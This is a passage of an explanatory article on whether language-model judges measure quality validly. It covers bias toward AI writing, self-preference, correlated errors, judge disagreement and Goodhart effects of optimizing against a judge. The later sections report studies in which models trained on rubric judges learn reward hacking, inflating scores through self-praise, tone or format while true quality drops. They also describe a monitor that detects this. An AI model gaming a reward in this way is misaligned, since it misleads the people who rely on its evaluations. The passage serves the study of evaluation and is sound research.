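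People's ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. The table gives the AI stories' lead on five of these dimensions.

| Dimension | AI lead, people | AI lead, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
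| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |

The judge scored AI stories above human ones by a much wider margin than people did on novelty and fluency, but by about the same margin on overall creativity. The judge's creativity result was statistically significant because its scores varied so little, with human stories averaging 4.90 and every AI story getting a 5. Surprise was the only dimension on which the judge and people rated different groups higher, and the difference in people's ratings there could easily be due to chance.

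Every AI story also got a perfect score on effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value. The loading is effectively zero at the top of the scale, because a better story can't get a higher score. The judge therefore couldn't rank GPT-5.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these dimensions, even with a thousand stories from each.

The Llama judge's bias seems better described as a preference for AI writing in general than as self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use, because Llama wrote none of the stories. The size of the bias is uncertain. Each story had only about two human ratings, the human and AI stories answered different prompts, and the human raters could read the stories in Italian translation.

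A bias toward AI writing makes it harder for a judge to pass a known-groups test with human experts. A judge that passes may still have the bias, because a large enough gap in quality would outweigh it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge's lack of knowledge can also affect its scores for some systems more than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random.

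Kim and colleagues then graded the models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, using the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. Some judges also greatly overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider.

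A hypothetical example shows when this would reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge gets 80 percent of questions right. Weaker models are right only on questions the judge also gets right, and stronger models are right on all of those and some others. When two models both get a question wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time.

| True accuracy | Both right | Same wrong answer | Accuracy according to the judge |
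|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 12% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 6% | 86% |
| 95% | 80% | 3% | 83% |

The two models weaker than the judge get the same 12-point bonus, so they stay in order. The two stronger models swap places, because the better model disagrees with the judge more often. A model related to the judge could also outscore a more accurate unrelated model. If the related model was right 65 percent of the time but shared the judge's wrong answer on 90 percent of the questions both missed, it would score 83 percent, ahead of the unrelated model with a true accuracy of 70 percent.

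Real models don't overlap this neatly, since a stronger model usually misses some questions the judge gets right. A judge that reads a whole memo might also recognize a good argument it wouldn't have produced itself.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can do this. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. The table gives GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with the human graders when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

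| Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o could sometimes recognize a correct answer it hadn't produced itself, but not reliably. Giving it its own answer as a reference seems to have made its judgments worse on the questions it had gotten wrong. Phi-4, a smaller model, agreed with the graders slightly less often than expected by chance (−0.08) on questions it couldn't answer, but its agreement rose to 0.75 with a human reference.

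The reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers after people had checked them, and 0.46 when given no reference. With subtly wrong references, it was 0.21. Wrong references are a real danger. Krumdick and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions.

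In the linear model, these judges had a high loading on correctness for questions they could answer and a much lower one for the rest. Suppose version A is better than version B on difficult memos and equally good on routine ones. If the judge can't work out the difficult cases, most of A's advantage will be missing from the scores, and a small preference for B's style could reverse the ranking. Today's judges can answer far more questions than GPT-4o could, but the systems they judge have improved too.

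### Self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Eight current models answered 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

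The main measure is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. It was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. This table shows half of the judges and why the choice of measure matters.

| Judge | Extra places for its own answers | Extra points (0 to 5 scale) | Own answer beat a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
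| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer above a competitor's, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus 5's answers first by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them much higher than the other judges did. Presumably it scored every system's answers strictly, which lowers the scores without changing the ranking.

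The effect was large enough to change GPT-5.6 Sol's place in the ranking. Its win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, compared with about 4.7 from the other judges. It would therefore come first or second among the eight models by its own ranking, while the full panel put it fourth.

Removing the rubric barely changed the average effect, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Revealing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places on a sample of 200. Hiding names therefore gives little protection. The judges are probably responding to something in the answers, such as style, choice of evidence or a shared view of what a good answer contains.

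A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would score highly, so it isn't surprising that it scores its own answers higher than other judges do. The experiment shows that the eight judges don't share one scale, but not which judge's scale is closest to physicians' judgment. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest another explanation for apparent self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. They tested this by keeping the same judge and replacing its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it isn't favoring its own answer.

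Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In the linear model, most of the apparent increase in the intercept for the judge's own answers was a low loading on questions it found hard. Some models still favored themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than it favored other models' wrong answers.

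The models were older than those in the medical study, and for open-ended tasks other language models judged which answers were worse. But the criticism may apply to the medical study too. If a model misses a fault in its own answer that the other judges detect, it will rank that answer higher than they do, even if it would be just as likely to miss the same fault in an answer it didn't write.

Other attempts to control for quality have found less bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposed comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for the quality of each model's output. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own work, but nearly every other judge also rated that work highly. Wang and colleagues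 found no material self-preference in FinProBench, though 20 tasks may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

An average near zero is only partly reassuring, because a company normally uses one judge and needs to know how that judge behaves with the systems it is comparing. The ten-judge study found substantial variation between judges, so some may have favored their own work while others marked it down. The medical study also found a wide range, from 0.32 to 2.94 places.

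The risk also depends on what changes between versions. Any bias the judge has toward a model's writing will mostly cancel out if A and B both use that model, but not if B switches to a model from the judge's own family.

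## What agreement and disagreement between judges show

Suppose the company tries two judges, and both score the lawyers' memos far above the old model's. It then has each judge compare versions A and B on 2,000 tasks. One judge picks A in 55 percent of pairs, and the other picks B in 55 percent. With this many tasks, neither result is likely to be noise.

If the company uses both judges to measure the same construct, at least one of these rankings is wrong, and both are wrong if the versions are equally good. The company can't use the known-groups test to choose between the judges, because both passed it. Comparing the margins by which they passed doesn't help either, since bias can also widen the gap between the groups' scores.

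The company could argue that the judges measure different things, such as thoroughness and clarity. Both rankings might then be right, but the company would have to decide which quality it wants. The known-groups result wouldn't help it choose, because the lawyers' memos are presumably better in both respects.

### Five judges and nine chatbots

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found similar disagreements among recent judges. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Five models judged the same pairs of answers, and Han and Kim ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's choices and by the votes. For the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear winner among voters, the last column shows how many of each judge's statistically significant results matched the voters, out of the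 total.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Results matching voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Nine chatbots form 36 pairs. Haiku ranked 2 of those pairs in the opposite order from the voters, and Luna reversed 15. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be why it did so badly. The votes measure which answers Arena users like, and those aren't always the better ones. Opus and Sonnet may have agreed with voters less than Haiku did because they gave more weight to correctness, though the study didn't test this.

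Developers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another provider. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including one they both got wrong, so checking one against the other added nothing. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree produced 8 conclusions, 7 of them right, and left the other 15 pairs without one. The second judge helped filter out a bad judge's mistakes, but its agreement didn't guarantee that a conclusion was right.

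Judges have agreed much more closely on other benchmarks. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on research work, rankings from three judges had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, and changing the judge mainly reordered neighboring models. This is reassuring for most uses of a leaderboard, but the company's two versions would probably be neighbors, so changing the judge could reverse their order. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average tau of 0.91. The paper suggests that the judges were "responding to genuine quality differences", but a style that all four liked could also produce this agreement.

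### Noise, severity and different ideas of quality

The company can test whether two judges disagree because of noise by running each of them again. When Han and Kim ran their judges three times, Flash-Lite gave identical verdicts on every comparison and Luna on 81 percent. That noise is too small to explain why the two judges' rankings differed so much.

But a judge that is consistent from run to run can still make mistakes that are scattered randomly over the comparisons. Han and Kim simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates but made their mistakes at random, and every real judge's tau was within the simulated range. Nine chatbots are too few to detect a systematic difference from the rankings alone. The win rates that the judges gave particular providers are better evidence of one. Luna gave Anthropic's chatbots a win rate 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did,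 and Haiku gave them one 10.4 points lower.

Judges can also differ in severity. If one judge is harsher than another by the same amount on every memo, their scores will differ but their rankings won't. The company can check for this by comparing how well the judges agree on scores with how well they agree on rankings. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges agreed on rankings almost as little as they agreed on scores, so differences in severity explained little of the disagreement.

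The remaining possibility is that the judges have different ideas of quality. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to pick the better answer in 50,013 pairs. The judges also compared the answers separately on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. On average, two judges agreed on the better answer 74 percent of the time and on the attributes 88 percent of the time.

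In one pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges in that analysis judged plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight chose plan A, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights of any two judges correlated at 0.61 on average, while each judge's own weights were nearly the same when estimated from either half of the data. The judges therefore weight the attributes in stable but different ways, so running them more often won't make them agree.

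The judges disagreed about accuracy as well as priorities, and when two judges disagree about accuracy, at least one must be wrong. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent.

### The 21-judge audit

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the audit that found almost no preference for longer answers. It tested judges from nine providers on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which includes human preferences; RewardBench; and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

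They compared the judges with each benchmark's labels, not with one another, but their figures still give a minimum and a maximum for how often two judges disagreed. If one judge matches a share *a* of the labels and another matches a share *b*, the two disagree on at least |a − b| of the pairs and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b).

On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6 percent of the labels and Llama 3.3 70B matched 66.4 percent. If both judged every pair, they disagreed with each other on at least 29 percent. On MT-Bench, they matched people's judgments on 84.8 and 84.1 percent of comparisons. Two judges with such similar rates of agreement with people could disagree with each other on anywhere from 1 to 31 percent of comparisons.

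Llama ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th. The judges' scores were close together on MT-Bench, so a small difference could move a judge several places. But Llama's chance-corrected agreement also fell, from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, while Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Norman and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure different constructs. If so, a judge can predict well which answer people like and still be bad at finding the correct one.

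Their main warning is that raw agreement overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, for instance, Opus 4.6's 84.8 percent corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.49. They say this is because judges would agree with a third of the labels by chance. But with a chance rate of one third, the corrected figure would be

(0.848 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77.

Ties probably account for much of the remaining drop. The raw percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while the corrected figures seem to include them. The warning is reasonable, but the gap on MT-Bench doesn't measure chance agreement alone.

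They also found that a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it ran, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split.

### How much the stated criteria explain

Two judges given the same criteria may use them differently. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models judge answers on Arena-Hard. Each model scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used regression to measure how much of the variation in verdicts the five scores left unexplained.

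| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87 to 90% |

If a judge added up its five scores with any fixed weights, the regression would leave nothing unexplained. DeepSeek's verdicts must therefore have depended mostly on noise or on something other than its scores for the criteria, and the regression can't show which. Today's judges may follow their criteria much better. A low unexplained share wouldn't establish validity either, since a judge could score all five criteria badly and then add up those scores perfectly.

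Most pairs of the five criteria had correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't tell the criteria apart. This is plausible, but the correlations could also be high because better models write answers that are better on all five.

In one study, the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance after the verdicts were converted to Elo ratings. The paper argues that the conversion hides the uncertainty in individual verdicts. A leaderboard can therefore look orderly even if the judge has a bias that affects every prompt.

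### What item response models recover

Psychologists have long had to separate how good a piece of work is from how strict its grader was. Item response models make a similar separation for tests. They assume that the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and they estimate both from the pattern of answers because neither can be observed directly. Many-facet models add other influences, such as the strictness of a grader.

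Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied a many-facet model to judges that scored summaries from 1 to 5. For any two neighboring scores, c and c + 1, the model is

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the latent trait, usually described as the quality of the output. The judge's severity is ρ, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to get from c to c + 1.

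Suppose a memo has θ = 1.5, the criterion has δ = 0, and moving from a 3 to a 4 has τ = 0.5. For a lenient judge with ρ = −0.5, the right side is 1.5, so when the judge gives the memo a 3 or a 4, it gives a 4 about 82 percent of the time. For a strict judge with ρ = 0.5, the right side is 0.5 and the figure is about 62 percent. In this model, a difference in severity can therefore produce different scores even when the judges agree about the memo.

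The investigator knows only the scores and looks for the values of θ, ρ, δ and τ that best fit the scores. A judge that scores most memos lower than the other judges do gets a higher ρ, and a memo that most judges score higher than other memos gets a higher θ.

The model can remove judges' severity, but not a preference that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives extra points to memos with headings. The model then gives those memos a higher θ, because a judge's severity, ρ, is the same for every memo and can't account for the difference. In terms of S = Q + B + E, θ contains Q plus the part of B that the judges share. Adding judges with the same preference only makes the estimate of this sum more precise.

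In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) call θ "genuine quality", but they fit their model to one judge's scores under several wordings of the same prompt, so a stable bias in that judge would affect all the wordings and end up in θ. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use a similar model for a panel and call its latent variable the panel's "underlying consensus preference", which seems more accurate.

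Cong and colleagues found that language models' estimates can be highly reliable but correlate weakly with people's. They fitted the statistical model separately to scores from 17 small open models and from eight people for the same 1,600 summaries. The language models' estimates of θ had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the people's, but the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when only the larger language models and the three human experts were included. Weak judges and inexpert people therefore accounted for much of the low correlation, but this could not be detected from the reliability of 0.95.

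Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) proved a more general limit in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. Suppose a judge is better than chance and makes the same kinds of errors for every system. If it only marks answers right or wrong, its scores will rank the systems correctly, given enough questions. With three or more score levels, the scores can fit opposite rankings equally well, no matter how many judges there are.

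For example, suppose a judge gives system A 25 percent 1s, 50 percent 2s and 25 percent 3s, and gives system B half 1s and half 3s. Both average 2. Suppose also that the judge always scores true 1s and 3s correctly but makes one kind of mistake on true 2s. A is really better than B if the judge sometimes scores true 2s as 1s, but worse if it sometimes scores them as 3s. We can't tell from the scores alone which mistake the judge makes.

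### When every judge has the answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found almost no disagreement between judges, including between cheaper and more expensive ones. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, mostly with an official answer and a rubric. Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and the judge's identity explained 0.2 percent.

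The 0.2 percent covers only differences in the judges' severity. Disagreement about which answers are better falls under a separate 4.3 percent, which covers cases where particular judges scored particular answers unusually high or low. The 95.6 percent also includes differences between easy and hard questions, which don't help to rank the models. The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the judges would agree about two models of similar quality.

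Lin then had the judges grade 12 of the questions again with less guidance. Reliability here is the share of score variance that comes from differences between answers.

| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Nine of the 12 questions had an official answer. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answers as well made the judges more generous and much less consistent. The judges still separated good answers from bad ones on questions they could work out themselves, but the spread between the models' scores fell by about two-thirds on questions that depended on the official answer.

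This agreement seems to come mostly from the shared answer key. When the key is right, following it measures correctness well, so the agreement also reflects quality. If the key were wrong, the judges would probably agree almost as well on wrong scores, and the reliability figure would hardly change. Lin checked that blank answers scored zero and official answers about 99 percent, but the judges had been given those official answers. No person graded the models' answers.

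Essays resemble legal memos more than most of these questions do. At every level of guidance, the six configurations' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Without human grades, Lin couldn't determine which.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model judge with human graders. The benchmark has 25 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets, and people graded the work on 10 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the human grades when it judged without a rubric, and 0.63 when it used a rubric written by a finance professional.

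This is good evidence that the rubric helped, since the human grades provide a check that Lin's study lacked. However, the human graders used the same rubric, so some of the improvement may come from the judge and the graders following the same point scheme. In addition, the judge without the rubric had to use a scoring guide written by someone with no financial expertise. People graded at most 30 pieces of work, so a rough 95 percent interval for the 0.63 runs from 0.34 to 0.81.

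Even with the rubric, the judge scored the AI systems too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5 over all 25 tasks. On the 10 tasks that people graded, they gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9 and the human experts' work an average of 77.2. Comparing the judge's score for GPT-5.4 with the people's score for the experts would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 had done better. When different graders score the two groups, a difference in how strictly they grade can reverse a known-groups result.

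### What a majority vote adds

The company could use three judges and go with the majority. Suppose each judge picks the better memo 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose all three judges are wrong together on 10 percent of pairs, perhaps because the worse memo in those pairs has a style they all like. On the other 90 percent, their errors are independent and each judge is right 88.9 percent of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80 percent. The last row of the table covers judges that make exactly the same mistakes.

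| Errors | Majority right | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Shared on 10% of pairs | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Identical | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With independent errors, a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. In the second row, where the judges share some mistakes, it is wrong about one time in seven. That makes unanimous verdicts slightly less reliable than 2-to-1 splits, which are right 88.9 percent of the time, because the shared mistakes are always unanimous. Nine judges with independent errors would be right 98 percent of the time, but if all the judges make the same mistakes on 10 percent of cases, adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 90 percent.

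Real judges' errors are far from independent, as their shared wrong answers on multiple-choice questions suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one data set, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers AI agents' use of software tools, a jury of six judges also only matched its best member.

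Han and Kim's three cheapest judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8 percent of the comparisons where each of them picked a winner. If the judges' errors were independent, this would happen in only 3.5 percent. But each comparison had just one voter, so in some of these cases the judges may have been right and the voter's choice unusual.

A panel is still useful when the company doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's data, the majority vote of all five judges agreed with the voters on 20 of 21 significant results. That is slightly worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, but far better than Luna. The company would need human labels to know to avoid Luna.

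Disagreement can also help the company decide which memos its lawyers should read. Ba and colleagues found that majority votes were wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items across five benchmarks. They estimated the risk that each verdict was wrong from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement and, where possible, their sensitivity to changes in the prompt. On MMLU, the majority was wrong on 23 percent of all items but on only 6 percent of the half with the lowest estimated risk. The company could send the riskier memos to its lawyers, but it should include some of the others, because a bias that every judge shares can give a wrong verdict a low estimated risk.

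## Outputs optimized against the judge

In the known-groups test, nobody chose the lawyers' memos or the old model's memos by their scores. Suppose the company has its model write 16 drafts of each memo and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The company has selected these drafts by their scores, so they are a different population from the memos in the test.

### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

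Give quality and surface features equal weight in the earlier score model, so that J = q + s + e. Let q, s and the noise e be independent and follow bell curves with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's score is above average by

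1.77 × 1.73 = 3.06.

Since q, s and e contribute equally to the variance, each supplies a third of this gain, or 1.02 points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that when the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times quality's share of the variance.

The selection is worth doing because it improves the memos, but the judge's scores overstate the improvement threefold, which can reverse a known-groups result. Suppose the lawyers' memos are 2 points better than the model's and have the same surface features on average. When the company takes the model's memos at random, the judge prefers the lawyer's memo in 79 percent of pairs and passes the test. When the company takes the memo the judge scores highest out of each 16, the judge gives the model's memos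 an average of 3.06 and the lawyers' an average of 2, although the lawyers' are still better by 0.98.

If the noise changes from run to run, scoring the winners again removes its contribution and lowers the model's average to 2.04. That is still slightly above the lawyers' average, because the contribution from surface features remains.

This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this form regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team improves, but by less than expected from the players' heights. In this form, selecting harder on the measure always improves quality.

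### When higher scores mean worse work

Quality can fall if surface features compete with it. Suppose memos have a two-page limit, so that headings and summaries leave less room for analysis. Among the model's drafts, let q and s have a correlation of −0.6, and suppose the judge gives s twice the weight of q. The standard deviation of the scores is then 1.90. Choosing the best of 16 raises the average score by 3.35 but changes average quality by

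1.77 × (1 − 2 × 0.6) / 1.90 = −0.19.

This judge could pass even a known-groups test with matched surface features. If the lawyers' memos were 2 points better, with the same average s and the same pattern within the group, the judge would prefer them in 77 percent of pairs. It responds to quality, but the drafts it scores highest are slightly worse than average.

In that example, quality falls from the start. It can also rise first and fall later if a feature helps only up to a point. Suppose *s* extra pages of explanation change a memo's true quality by s − s²/4, while the judge adds s points.

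| Extra pages | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | +4 | 0 |
| 6 | +6 | −3 |

If no memo in the known-groups test had more than two extra pages, the company would have tested the judge only in the range where longer memos are better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, because optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where the measure tracked the goal.

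### Rare but very large errors

The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. In the model with independent q, s and e, suppose that one draft in 1,000, whatever its quality, gets an error so large that it beats every draft without such an error. If several drafts have such errors, the one with the largest wins. Drafts that win this way are no better on average than the other drafts.

| Drafts to choose from | Quality gain, ordinary noise | Quality gain, with rare huge errors |
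|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 0.00 |

A known-groups test with a few hundred memos could easily include no such error, or include one that barely changes the averages. But when a draft is chosen from 10,000, the choice almost always depends on these errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Let a score be the true value V plus an independent error X, and keep only outputs that score above a threshold t. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and V is not, then the average of V among the kept outputs returns toward its average over all outputs as t rises. If X has light enough tails, as with a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, the average of V keeps growing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application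 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The table's last column ends in the weak form, because choosing among 10,000 drafts is no better than taking one at random.

Developers who train a model on a judge's scores often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty doesn't guarantee better outputs when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely changing its behavior.

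Heavy tails are probably not the company's main problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A rubric score also has a maximum, which limits how large an error can be. When quality falls under optimization, Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that error and quality are not independent, as in the two-page memos.

### The measurements of 2022

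Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in reward models. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As optimization continued, the scores from the small models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

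For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β are fitted constants. R peaks when d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. So if quality peaked at the best of 16, it would fall back to its original level by about the best of 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

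They point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because quality would then always rise with the score. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form. Larger reward models held up better, but no people rated the answers, so the experiment shows how far a small model departs from a large one, not how far either departs from human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall when training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

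### Adding a known bias to a rubric judge

Several 2026 studies looked for the same pattern when the reward comes from a language model that applies a rubric. In these studies, reward hacking means that training raises the judge's score without improving the work. It is hard to observe in practice because nobody knows the true quality of each answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. They write a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise (S = Q + B + E). An ordinary judge scored each answer, a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular tone, and training used the total. They could therefore track the ordinary score and the bonus separately, though the ordinary score is only a judge's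 estimate of quality.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals had each passed a threshold: the gap between the total and the ordinary score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

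| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Six runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features common in them. A known-groups test is worst at separating these same features from quality, so training may first exploit the biases that the test is most likely to miss.

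The damage was sometimes large. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But the damage did not always show up in a second judge's scores. On the instruction task, compared with ordinary training, the self-praise bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7 but raised the score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model judge, from 8.5 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same habits.

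They also built an agent to find the start of hacking from training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The better version was off by 20 steps on average and detected all six cases, while simpler monitors that evaluated each step in isolation missed three. This is promising, but each run had only one added bias, and a real judge has several biases at once.

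### Training with a cheap judge and checking with a stronger one

When no artificial bias has been introduced, investigators can compare the training judge with a stronger judge not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

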